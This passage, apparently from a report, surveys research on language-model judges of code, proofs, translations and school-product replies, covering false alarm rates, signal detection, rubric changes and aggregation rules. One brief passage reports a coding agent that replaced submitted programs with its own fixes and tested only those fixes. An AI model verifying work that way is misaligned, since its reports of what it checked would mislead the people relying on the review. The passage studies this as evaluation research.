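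A second check can help without any extra training. Pseudo-formalisation ends with one, which compares the reported errors with the original proof. Barkallah and colleagues tested the method without this check on the competition-level proofs, by having the final call accept every reported error as real and only assign it to a step of the original proof. The method then did worse than simply asking the model to list errors. Checking each module separately evidently produces many false findings, some caused by the rewriting, and the final check removes enough of them to make the method worthwhile.

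Ospanov and colleagues applied a related idea to grades. In their method, a model writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the justifications are, with more attempts spent on the promising grades. Compared with taking the most common of 16 ordinary grades, this raised agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but left DeepSeek V4 Flash at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, and the test again scored only the grade, so the method could still choose a persuasive justification that cites an imaginary error.

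Shao and colleagues eventually used their checks to replace the human labellers. The judge writes many separate analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a problem, the second model reviews that analysis several times, and it counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm the problem. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough valid analyses agree on that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to a person or are dropped from the dataset.

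This procedure eases the trade-off seen with CriticGPT. Writing more analyses makes it more likely that at least one identifies a real defect, and the reviews then filter out invented defects. Shao and colleagues say that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. But the reviews, like extra checklist questions, can't remove mistakes that both models share.

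## Does asking for defects make a judge reject sound work?

A judge that invents defects wastes the reader's time, and it does more harm if it also rejects the work. Programming is a good place to test whether asking for defects causes these rejections, because researchers can give a judge the same correct program with different prompts and count how often the judge rejects it.

### The overcorrection experiment

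Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used over 700 short programming tasks from three collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The judge read the requirement and one of the programs, without running it, under one of three prompts:

- Verdict: answer yes or no to whether the program meets the requirement.
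- Verdict and explanation: answer, then explain the answer.
- Verdict, explanation and fix: answer, then, if the answer is no, explain the problem and correct the program.

These are the results for the 164 HumanEval tasks:

| Judge | False alarms: verdict | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Misses: verdict | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
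| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. Jin and Chen call this tendency overcorrection, and it was much milder in Claude and Gemini. Asking Mistral to explain its verdict lowered its false alarm rate on all three collections, but asking for a fix as well raised the rate above its starting point on all three.

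The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and 89% when it also gave an explanation and a fix. In the 2026 version, those figures are 26% and 73%. Within the 2026 paper, Claude's false alarm rate for the longest prompt is 36% in one table and 46% in another.

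### A stricter threshold or worse judgement?

A judge could reject more correct programs because it now needs less suspicion to say no, or because it has become worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-no decisions, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each program arouses some amount of suspicion, that buggy programs arouse more on average, and that the judge rejects anything above a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of program, the distance between the two averages is:

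d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but leaves d′ alone. Applied to the HumanEval results, the formula gives:

| Judge | d′, verdict only | d′, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.61 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.03 | 2.01 |
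| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 |

All four changes are small enough to be due to chance, so these judges seem mainly to have become stricter. This is clearest for Gemini, whose false alarms rose and misses fell by almost exactly the amounts a stricter threshold would produce.

The data don't show whether asking for defects only moved GPT-4o's threshold or also made it worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones. Its d′ was 2.61 when it gave only a verdict. If only the threshold had moved, a false alarm rate of 73% would come with about one miss in 1,600 buggy programs, so we would expect no misses among the 164 tested. But a true miss rate of 1% could also easily produce no misses among 164, and d′ would then have fallen to 1.7.

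Whichever explanation is right, the new threshold is bad for most purposes. GPT-4o's accuracy on the HumanEval programs, half of which are buggy, fell from 86% to 63%. A threshold this strict makes sense only if a missed bug is far worse than a false alarm.

### A verdict that comes before the reasons

All three prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge is unlikely to be rejecting programs because of defects it invented to have something to explain. Language models write their answers in order, so unless a judge reasons privately before answering, which GPT-4o does not, its explanation cannot influence a verdict it has already written.

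However, the instructions can influence the verdict because the judge reads them before it answers. Mentioning a fix may suggest that something is broken. The longest prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix only "if your answer was NO", so a judge that answers yes skips most of the requested output. Jin and Chen did not test these possibilities separately, but they acknowledge that a more detailed prompt may imply a stricter standard of review.

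The explanations sometimes contradict the verdicts, which is further evidence that the verdicts do not depend on them. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict, and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own responses. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected a program and then described it as correct. When Gemini contradicted itself, it had usually accepted a program and then described a defect.

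If the verdict's position matters, moving it to the end should change the error rates. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested this with 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs, written in the language Verilog. The experiment varied whether the verdict came first or last and whether the judge had to trace the design's behaviour step by step. It covered the three judges that had gained most from a prompt combining both changes:

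| Order of the answer | GPT-4.1, false alarms / misses | GPT-4.1 mini, false alarms / misses | Gemma 4 31B, false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 59% / 2% | 54% / 3% | 39% / 4% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61% / 4% | 59% / 4% | 34% / 2% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33% / 11% | 24% / 13% | 27% / 3% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19% / 9% | 18% / 14% | 16% / 4% |

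A longer explanation cut false alarms by more than half when it came before the verdict, but made little difference when it came after. Gemma became better at telling sound work from defective work, as its d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.8 with no more misses. GPT-4.1 mini mostly became more lenient, and its d′ rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0. Judges that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

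### What the judges objected to

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 rejections of correct programs by their main objection. Four kinds made up 87% of them. The examples below are illustrations for a correct program that returns the largest number in a list:

| Objection | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error: the judge says the method is wrong, often without an input that shows it | 48.2% | "The loop does not compare the numbers properly." |
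| Added requirement: the judge demands something the task does not | 14.1% | "It should ignore duplicates." |
| Boundary error: the judge claims that the program mishandles a limit | 13.2% | "The loop stops before the last number." |
| Misread requirement: the judge misunderstands the task | 11.7% | "It should return the position of the number." |

The remaining objections included imagined crashes, unlikely inputs, wrong assumptions about data types, rounding, speed and style. Complaints about speed and style were rare, so telling a judge to ignore style would prevent few of these rejections. Jin and Chen suggest making the judge quote the requirement the program violates and give an input on which it fails. They did not test this, but it would at least make vague claims of logic errors easy to check.

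Mahmud found similar objections in hardware review. Judges misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented timing or reset requirements, and rejected valid constructs from a newer version of the language.

### Newer judges and corrected labels

All of these counts depend on the "correct" programs being correct. Farrag (2026) checked this in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* while repeating Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

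The original MBPP data had a serious flaw. Its test code defined the checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, which meant that one wrongly labelled program could count against a judge several times. Farrag ran the programs against stronger tests, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, and then looked for inputs on which the supposedly correct programs failed. Each correction lowered the false alarm rate:

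| Judges and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five judges, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer judges, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer judges, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer judges, labels also corrected after the search for failures | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the same labels, the newer judges rejected correct programs about a third as often as the original ones. Asking for an explanation and a fix still made them reject correct programs about 1.4 to 1.6 times as often, but the increase was only 2.2 percentage points on the most carefully corrected labels. The miss rate barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

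Some of the objections that looked invented were right. Of the "correct" programs that passed the stronger tests, 135 had been rejected by at least one judge, and 77 of these turned out to be defective. Farrag found no defect in 23, and most of the other 35 were ambiguous. One defective program was meant to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the other defects appeared only with extremely large numbers, and a reasonable reviewer might ignore those.

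This makes Jin and Chen's taxonomy harder to interpret, since some "boundary errors" may have been real. Farrag's lowest false alarm rates may instead be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that judges had rejected and could have missed defects in accepted ones.

The effect also seems smaller in stronger models. On the labels checked with stronger tests, the longest prompt raised false alarms by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by 1.9 points for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The increase was 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash and 2.1 points for the stronger Qwen 3.7 Plus.

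#### What the extra false alarms buy

A developer who has to repair a program may accept a few more false alarms in exchange for a diagnosis. Farrag estimates what happens to 100 programs of which 10 are buggy:

| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | None | 9.2 |

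Nine working repairs seem worth two more false alarms, provided someone checks the repairs. When a judge rejected a program that was still classed as correct after all the checks, 29% of its proposed fixes broke the program or failed to run. A system that applied every fix automatically would damage some sound work. A system that uses only the verdict gets no benefit from the repairs to offset the extra false alarms.

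Being able to run code did not prevent false alarms in a small additional test. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, rejected 26 of 143 correct HumanEval programs. In almost every review where it ran a command, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and then tested only the fix, which could not show whether the original program was broken.

#### Judges that accept too much

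Many current judges have high false alarm rates, but not all do. The 12 judges Mahmud tested rejected between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 59% (GPT-4.1) of correct hardware designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found the opposite pattern. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. The judges could read the whole codebase and run tests, and returned findings as well as a verdict. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they rejected 6–20% of the 35 correct changes but accepted 45–78% of the 55 wrong ones.

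Two features of the study probably explain much of the difference. The researchers prompted judges to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to report concerns about style, speed or complexity as feedback. The wrong changes were also unusually hard to spot, because the researchers chose ones that passed the original tests and, in most cases, failed stronger ones. For 32 of the 55, the developers' request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked, so some of the misses may have been reasonable.

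Shen and colleagues did not compare this format with a bare verdict, so their study cannot show how asking for findings affected the false alarm rate. It does show that a judge can report findings without rejecting most sound work. It also shows that a judge can lower its miss rate without raising more false alarms. Opus missed 67% of defects at low effort and 45% at high effort, and it rejected two correct changes at each setting.

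### Two attempts to reduce false alarms

#### Changing the prompt

In the 2025 version of their study, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that dropped the fix and put the verdict last. The "two-phase" prompt has the judge list everything the requirement demands, check the program against each item, and then decide whether it meets all the essential ones. The "behavioural comparison" prompt has the judge describe what the program should do, describe what it does, and compare the two. These are the resulting false alarm rates, with the plain verdict as the baseline:

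| Judge | HumanEval: verdict | Two-phase | Comparison | MBPP: verdict | Two-phase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 28.0% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 32.3% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 30.9% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 17.1% | 22.0% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Both prompts usually helped, but the two-phase prompt raised GPT-4o's rejection rate on correct MBPP programs by 15 percentage points. This may be because a list of requirements gives the judge more chances to find one that the program seems to fail. The test used only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how many bugs the new prompts would miss.

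#### Testing the fix

Jin and Chen's 2026 paper instead uses the proposed fix as evidence. When a judge rejects a program, software runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The outcome determines the final verdict:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Pass, because the fix changed nothing that matters |
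| Passes | Fails | Pass, because the fix broke a working program |
| Fails | Passes | Fail, because the fix repaired a real defect |
| Fails | Fails | The judge tries again up to twice, then the rejection stands |

The filter cut the five judges' average false-alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. It also led to a few more misses, with the average miss rate on HumanEval rising from 3.7% to 4.6%.

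Farrag first ran the filter with the same tests that define a correct program, but a team with such good tests would hardly need a judge. Farrag therefore reran it using only the examples printed in each requirement. False alarms on the Python programs fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, the same as with the benchmark's hidden tests. Much of what the filter does is compare the outputs of the two programs, which does not require knowing the right answer.

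The filter overturned only 32% of the false alarms in Farrag's test, a much smaller share than in the original study. In many of the remaining cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs, and when Farrag checked these against the requirement, the fix was usually right. The filter overturned 30 of the 58 rejections of programs with no proven defect. The filter can't help with work that software cannot run, such as the kettle reply.

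### When defects are rare

The studies so far used collections in which a third or more of the programs were defective. In a product that mostly works, even a low false alarm rate can produce a flood of false flags. Suppose a judge examines 10,000 outputs of which 10 are defective. It misses none of them and fails only 2% of the sound ones:

- defective outputs flagged: 10
- sound outputs flagged: 2% of 9,990, or about 200
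- total flags: about 210, of which fewer than 5% are real

In general, if b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is:

b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this to a judge that misses nothing:

| Share of outputs that are defective | Real flags at a 2% false alarm rate | Real flags at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
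| 10% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

A judge that looks almost perfect on a benchmark with equal numbers of sound and defective outputs can thus be nearly useless in production. This judge already catches every defect, so it can improve only by raising fewer false alarms. For half its flags to be real, its false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate of defects.

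Extra strictness also does more harm when defects are rare. At Farrag's lowest error rates, when a judge is asked for an explanation and a fix, 12% of its rejections are mistaken if 30% of programs are buggy, and 35% are mistaken if only 10% of programs are buggy.

In code review, this problem affects comments as well as verdicts. *CR-Bench* (2026) says that engineers who used tools such as CodeRabbit and Gemini Code Assist reported that noisy comments made them less productive and discouraged them from adopting the tools. The benchmark therefore measures the share of comments that are useful as well as the share of known bugs that a tool finds. Its successor, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), found that even the best tools caught only about a third of the known defects, so a tool changed to make fewer comments could miss some of the few bugs it now finds.

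### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had a large number of false alarms from judges that return only a pass or fail with a reason. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 such judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a reply that stops mid-sentence. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. The judges do not block replies.

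Over six months, the judges failed about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the failures and could not confirm 94% of them. Separately, an update to the model behind the factual accuracy judge cut that judge's pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, although the replies had not got worse.

The company made three changes:

- Unanimous panels: the same model judges a reply up to five times, and the reply fails only if every run fails it. The panel stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
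- A different model for each task: Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgements about tone and teaching, for example, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
- Softer rubrics: depending on the judge, a failure had to be unambiguous, dominate the reply or be evident from the reply as a whole, so that a single item on a checklist could no longer trigger it.

The old rubric for excessive praise, for instance, failed any reply that contained three phrases of strong praise close together. It therefore failed helpful feedback that praised a student's work and then corrected it. The new rubric fails a reply only if it contains at least five such phrases and they visibly crowd out the educational content.

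Rohlfs and colleagues tested the changes on 2,482 artificial cases designed to be difficult:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |

With 21 judges, each case has 21 chances of a false alarm. Across about 52,000 checks, the false alarm rate per check fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. The lower rate is close to the rate of confirmed failures, so about half of the remaining flags were real.

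Rewriting the rubrics probably mattered most, according to the company's records, but the study did not test each change separately. Five of the judges used a single run, so panels played no part in their improvement. In an early trial with three judges that monitor the most serious failures, moving from one run to three without changing the rubric cut flags by only about 40%. If false alarms had been independent between runs, three runs would have removed nearly all of them. Mahmud tried taking the majority of five runs with three hardware judges, and none improved, because most of their errors also recurred every time.

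The improvement may be smaller on new cases, because the company chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases it reports results on. Fixed rules helped dismiss many of the original 4,002 flags, whereas people reviewed all of the final 88. This difference could partly explain the increase from 24 to 43 real failures.

To check that the softer judges still caught serious problems, MagicSchool wrote 570 examples of unmistakable failures, and the judges caught all of them. These examples are little evidence of how well the judges catch borderline failures, which a panel that must be unanimous is most likely to miss. If each run independently has an 80% chance of catching a moderate defect, three runs will all catch it only 51% of the time, and five runs only 33%. The company puts cases on which the runs disagree in a separate, lower-priority list, which analysts can still check for defects.

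## Should the verdict be computed from the findings?

Each of MagicSchool's judges decides whether a reply fails, so the company had to rewrite the judges' rubrics to make them less strict. In another approach, the judge only reports defects, and software applies a fixed formula, called an aggregation rule, to turn them into a verdict. The same findings then always lead to the same verdict, and a team can change how strict the rule is without running the judge again.

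### The proposal and the test behind it

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach after testing a judge that reviews research. It proposes replacing the traditional paper with a structured folder that AI agents can use directly. The folder lists the project's claims, the experiments that support each one, the code, the results and the failed approaches. The judge, called the Rigor Auditor, scores the folder from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the evidence is relevant to the claims. It also lists findings, each with a severity, a quotation and a suggested correction, and gives an overall grade that depends on the average score.

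To test the auditor, the researchers took 23 folders made from machine-learning papers and planted five defects in each:

| Planted defect | Found |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the folder records as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| A claim presents a narrow result as universal | 23 of 23 |
| A claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
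| An "orphan" experiment supports a claim that does not exist | 5 of 23 |
| Total | 95 of 115 |

The auditor checks the evidence for each claim, so it rarely finds an orphan experiment, which belongs to no claim in the folder. Liu and colleagues suggest leaving orphans to a script. Their appendix describes one that already checks for orphans, citations of missing experiments, and claims that don't state what would disprove them. So 69 of the 115 planted defects break rules that software can check without a language model. The auditor found all 46 others.

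The auditor's scores did not reflect its findings. In 22 of the 23 folders, it labelled the recommendation of a failed approach as critical. Under the rubric, the relevant quality scores 1 when the record of failed approaches contradicts the claims, and 2 when the record is perfunctory. The auditor gave all 22 a 3 or a 4. In 17 folders, it also rounded its average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. Liu and colleagues conclude that models should produce findings rather than grades, and that software should compute the verdict from the findings.

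The two scoring errors need different remedies. Software that averaged the six scores would prevent the rounding, even if the judge kept choosing the scores. Correcting the lenient scores also requires deriving them from the findings. Liu and colleagues leave that to the next version of the auditor, so they have not tested their main proposal.

Rejecting every folder with a critical finding would have rejected at least 22 of the 23 folders in the test. But all 23 contained planted defects, so a rule that rejected everything would have done at least as well. Because the test included no sound folders, it can't show how many of them the rule would wrongly reject.

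The test did not measure the precision of the findings either. A planted defect counted as found if any finding named the affected claim or experiment, or mentioned an identifier unique to the defect, even if the finding's reason was wrong. The researchers did not score the auditor's other findings. An auditor that flagged every claim would have matched all 92 defects planted in claims. The real auditor may have described fewer than 95 defects correctly, and it may have invented others. A rule that rejects work for a single critical finding would reject a sound folder if the auditor invented one.

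### How well do the parts explain the whole?

The Rigor Auditor is not the only judge whose overall judgements depart from their parts. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, describe a way to measure the gap. A judge scores many responses on several criteria and also gives each one an overall verdict, here a number. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict from the criterion scores:

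overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × score₁ + … + βₖ × scoreₖ + error

A second version adds squares and products of the scores, so that an inaccuracy can count for more in a response that is also incomplete. The explained variance, R², is the share of variation in the overall verdicts that the better of the two versions accounts for. It is 1 if the criterion scores fully determine the verdict and 0 if they don't help to predict it.

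In an earlier paper, Feuer and other colleagues reported R² values from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Knowing every criterion score would reduce the typical error in predicting the verdict by about 5% for the DeepSeek judge and 49% for GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, so current judges may fall outside this range.

Feuer and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to influences outside the rubric. But random changes in the verdicts, or criterion scores that barely differ between responses, would also lower R². A high R² doesn't prove good judgement either, because a judge with a strong halo effect could have one even if it never considered the criteria separately.

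Computing the verdict from the criterion scores makes R² equal to 1 for any judge, provided the regression can express the rule. The judge becomes consistent, but may not become more accurate. If the judge's own overall verdict reflects a real defect that no criterion covers, such as the missing answer about postage in the kettle reply, the computed verdict misses it. RAND's experiments, in which the judge answered a list of items and software added up the answers, gave mixed results.

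Some benchmarks already overrule the judge when its verdict and its findings disagree. *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, has a judge return an overall verdict along with findings that each pass or fail, much like criterion checks. Software then sets the verdict:

- If any finding fails, the verdict is fail.
- If there are findings and they all pass, the verdict is pass.
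- If there are no findings, the judge's own verdict stands.

The last rule matters because an empty list can mean either that the judge found nothing wrong or that it rejected the work without recording why. A rule that relied only on the list would turn an unexplained rejection into a pass. *CXBench* keeps the rejection, which is safer if the judge noticed a real problem but adds a false alarm if it didn't. According to the benchmark's documentation, a verdict that matches the findings doesn't show that the findings are correct.

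### The precedent in translation

Translation researchers have computed scores from lists of errors for more than a decade. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2013, an annotator marks each error in a translation and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Each severity has a weight, and the score is the sum of these weights rather than a number the annotator chooses. In a common version, a minor error counts for 1 point and a major error for 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points.

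Language models can replace the annotator. GEMBA-MQM, a method from 2023, has GPT-4 mark the errors and then computes a score from their severities, essentially the approach Liu and colleagues propose for research. Its developers reported state-of-the-art accuracy at ranking translation systems. But a system ranking averages over many sentences, so it can be right even if the model misplaces many individual errors.

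Suppose a French sentence means "The shop opens on Tuesday", and the translation reads "The store opens on Thursday". A human annotator marks "Thursday" as a major error. A judge overlooks it but marks "store" as a major error, although "store" is fine:

| | Error marked | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | "Thursday" (major) | 5 |
| Judge | "store" (major) | 5 |

Computing the score from the findings does not prevent a judge from being right for the wrong reason. The score can be exactly right even when the judge's only finding is wrong.

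Researchers therefore test the score and the location of the errors separately. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translations with human error annotations, compares language models' MQM scores with those of people, and also measures span precision:

span precision = marked text that a person also marked ÷ all the text that the model marked

The judge in the example has a span precision of 0. A second version of the measure covers only major errors, and neither version penalises missed errors.

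Recent systems seem to have made clearer progress on predicting a translation's score than on finding its errors. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Google Translate entered in a 2025 competition for translation evaluators, both built on Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. MetricX-25 predicts the score directly and significantly outperformed its predecessor. GemSpanEval lists the errors with their severities and categories, and was competitive with XCOMET, a strong existing system for marking errors. These results are not on a common scale, so they don't show how much harder it is to find the errors than to predict the score.

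Google's team trained a separate model to predict the score instead of applying the MQM weights to the errors GemSpanEval identified. A predicted score can reflect a model's overall assessment of a translation even when the model can't identify specific errors. That is an advantage if only the score matters, but it doesn't help a translator who has to correct the text.

Juraska and colleagues also trained MetricX-25 to predict scores from a second kind of human evaluation, error span annotation. Annotators again mark the errors and their severities, but then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Marking errors first gives them a reason to read closely, and choosing the score lets them consider how the errors combine. Translation research therefore has precedents both for calculating a score from the listed errors and for having the person who listed them choose it.

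### Three rules for the same reply

Two replies to the customer with the kettle show how much the choice of formula matters. Reply A is polite, clear and right about the postage, but it gives the wrong deadline. Reply B gets every fact right but has five minor faults: it has no greeting, apologises for no reason, repeats a sentence and contains two typing errors.

The simplest rule fails any reply with a severe finding. An alternative is a weighted sum of penalties, with 5 for a severe finding and 1 for a minor one, as in MQM.

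Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, proposes a third rule, an average with adjustable strictness. The judge first scores each part of the work from 0 to 1. The power mean of the n scores is:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p moves the result towards the worst score, and raising it moves the result towards the best. For scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.7, the result is 0.77 when p is −10, 0.87 when p is 1 and 0.93 when p is 10.

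Suppose the judge scores the two replies on deadline, postage, tone, clarity and spelling. Reply A gets 0 for the deadline and 1 for everything else. Reply B gets 1 for the deadline and the postage and 0.7 for the other three. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Reply A (wrong deadline) | Reply B (five minor faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Any severe finding fails | Fail | Pass |
| Weighted sum of penalties (lower is better) | 5 | 5 |
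| Ordinary average, p = 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Strict power mean, p = −8 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Lenient power mean, p = 12.25 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

No pass mark for the weighted sum can separate the two replies. Raising the penalty for a severe fault from 5 to 25 would separate them, but the sum would then give much the same verdicts as the first rule unless a reply had dozens of minor faults.

The ordinary average barely distinguishes the replies, because four good scores make up for the wrong deadline. In Meshkov's medical example, an answer correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack, then recommends seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital immediately. Three of its four statements are right, so it averages 0.75 and passes if the pass mark is 0.7. Adding three more correct statements would raise the average to 0.86 but leave the advice just as dangerous.

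The lenient power mean even prefers the reply with the wrong deadline. Meshkov's full method includes a correction for this, which multiplies the result by:

(1 − share of parts that score 0)^(1.5 − T)

T is a setting from 0.1 (strict) to 1 (lenient) that also determines p. For reply A at the most lenient setting, the correction is 0.8^0.5, or about 0.89. That lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.88, below reply B.

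At strict settings, the power mean becomes a version of the first rule. When T is below about 0.46, p is negative and a single 0 brings the whole score down to almost 0. This may be why two of the strict settings Meshkov tested, 0.2 and 0.3, agreed equally well with human ratings on all three datasets.

Meshkov used GPT-4.1 mini to judge about 200 items from each set and compared the scores with human ratings. Replacing the power mean with an ordinary average changed the rank correlation by at most 0.008. Removing the correction for zeros had a larger effect on one set, lowering the correlation for the factual consistency of summaries from 0.667 to 0.610. Converting the judge's five-level answers to yes or no before combining them had the largest effect. The correlation for the relevance of summaries fell from 0.480 to 0.236, although the correlation for chatbot replies rose from 0.226 to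 0.256.

In this test, what the judge recorded therefore mattered more than how the software averaged it. But rank correlation is a poor test of strictness because it doesn't measure how harsh the scores are overall. Meshkov also did not compare the rules' pass-fail decisions.

All three rules also leave some of the decision to the judge. If the judge labels the wrong deadline in reply A a minor fault, the reply passes the first rule and loses only one point under the second. The judge can no longer round up an average, but it can still be lenient by understating a fault's severity. The Rigor Auditor almost always labelled recommending a failed approach as critical, but its grade came from its scores, so the label had little effect. Its labels might be less strict if they determined the grade.

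### How false alarms add up

A rule that fails work for any single defect has a more serious weakness, which gets worse as the list of checks grows. If each of n checks independently raises a false alarm on a share f of sound outputs, the share of sound outputs that fail at least one check is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 20 checks and a false alarm rate of 2% each, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Every check is right about 98% of sound outputs, yet the rule rejects a third of them:

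| Number of checks | 0.1% false alarms per check | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.6% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22% | 64% | 92% |

To wrongly reject no more than 5% of sound outputs with 20 checks, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26%.

The formula assumes that false alarms on different checks are unrelated. The rule would reject only 2% of sound work if all 20 checks went wrong on the same outputs, and 40% if no two went wrong on the same output. MagicSchool's results suggest that independence is a reasonable assumption for checks that look for different faults. Before the company's changes, its 21 judges flagged 7.7% of all checks, almost always wrongly. The formula predicts that 81% of cases would get at least one flag, and 84% did. After the changes, the judges flagged 0.17% of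 checks. The formula then predicts that 3.5% of cases would get a flag, and 2.9% did.

Asking a judge the same question 20 times gives it far fewer chances to go wrong, because judges often make the same mistake each time, as MagicSchool's did.

When a judge searches for any defect instead of making a fixed set of checks, every sentence is another opportunity to object, so a long output is more likely to fail than a short one of the same quality. Combining several searches adds more opportunities. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment that runs Gemini 2.5 Flash three times and counts a free-text defect if any run reports it, which raises both recall and false positives. When the judge returns a fixed label, the experiment takes the majority answer instead. A majority vote on free-text defects would first require working out which descriptions refer to the same defect.

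A team can reduce wrongful rejections by requiring two failed checks instead of one. In the 20-check example, this would lower the rate from 33% to 6%, but a reply whose only fault was the deadline could then pass. Alternatively, the team can let only severe faults decide the verdict, so that one such fault is still enough to reject an output. If five of the 20 checks concern severe faults, this rule rejects 9.6% of sound outputs, and the other 15 checks can still provide feedback.

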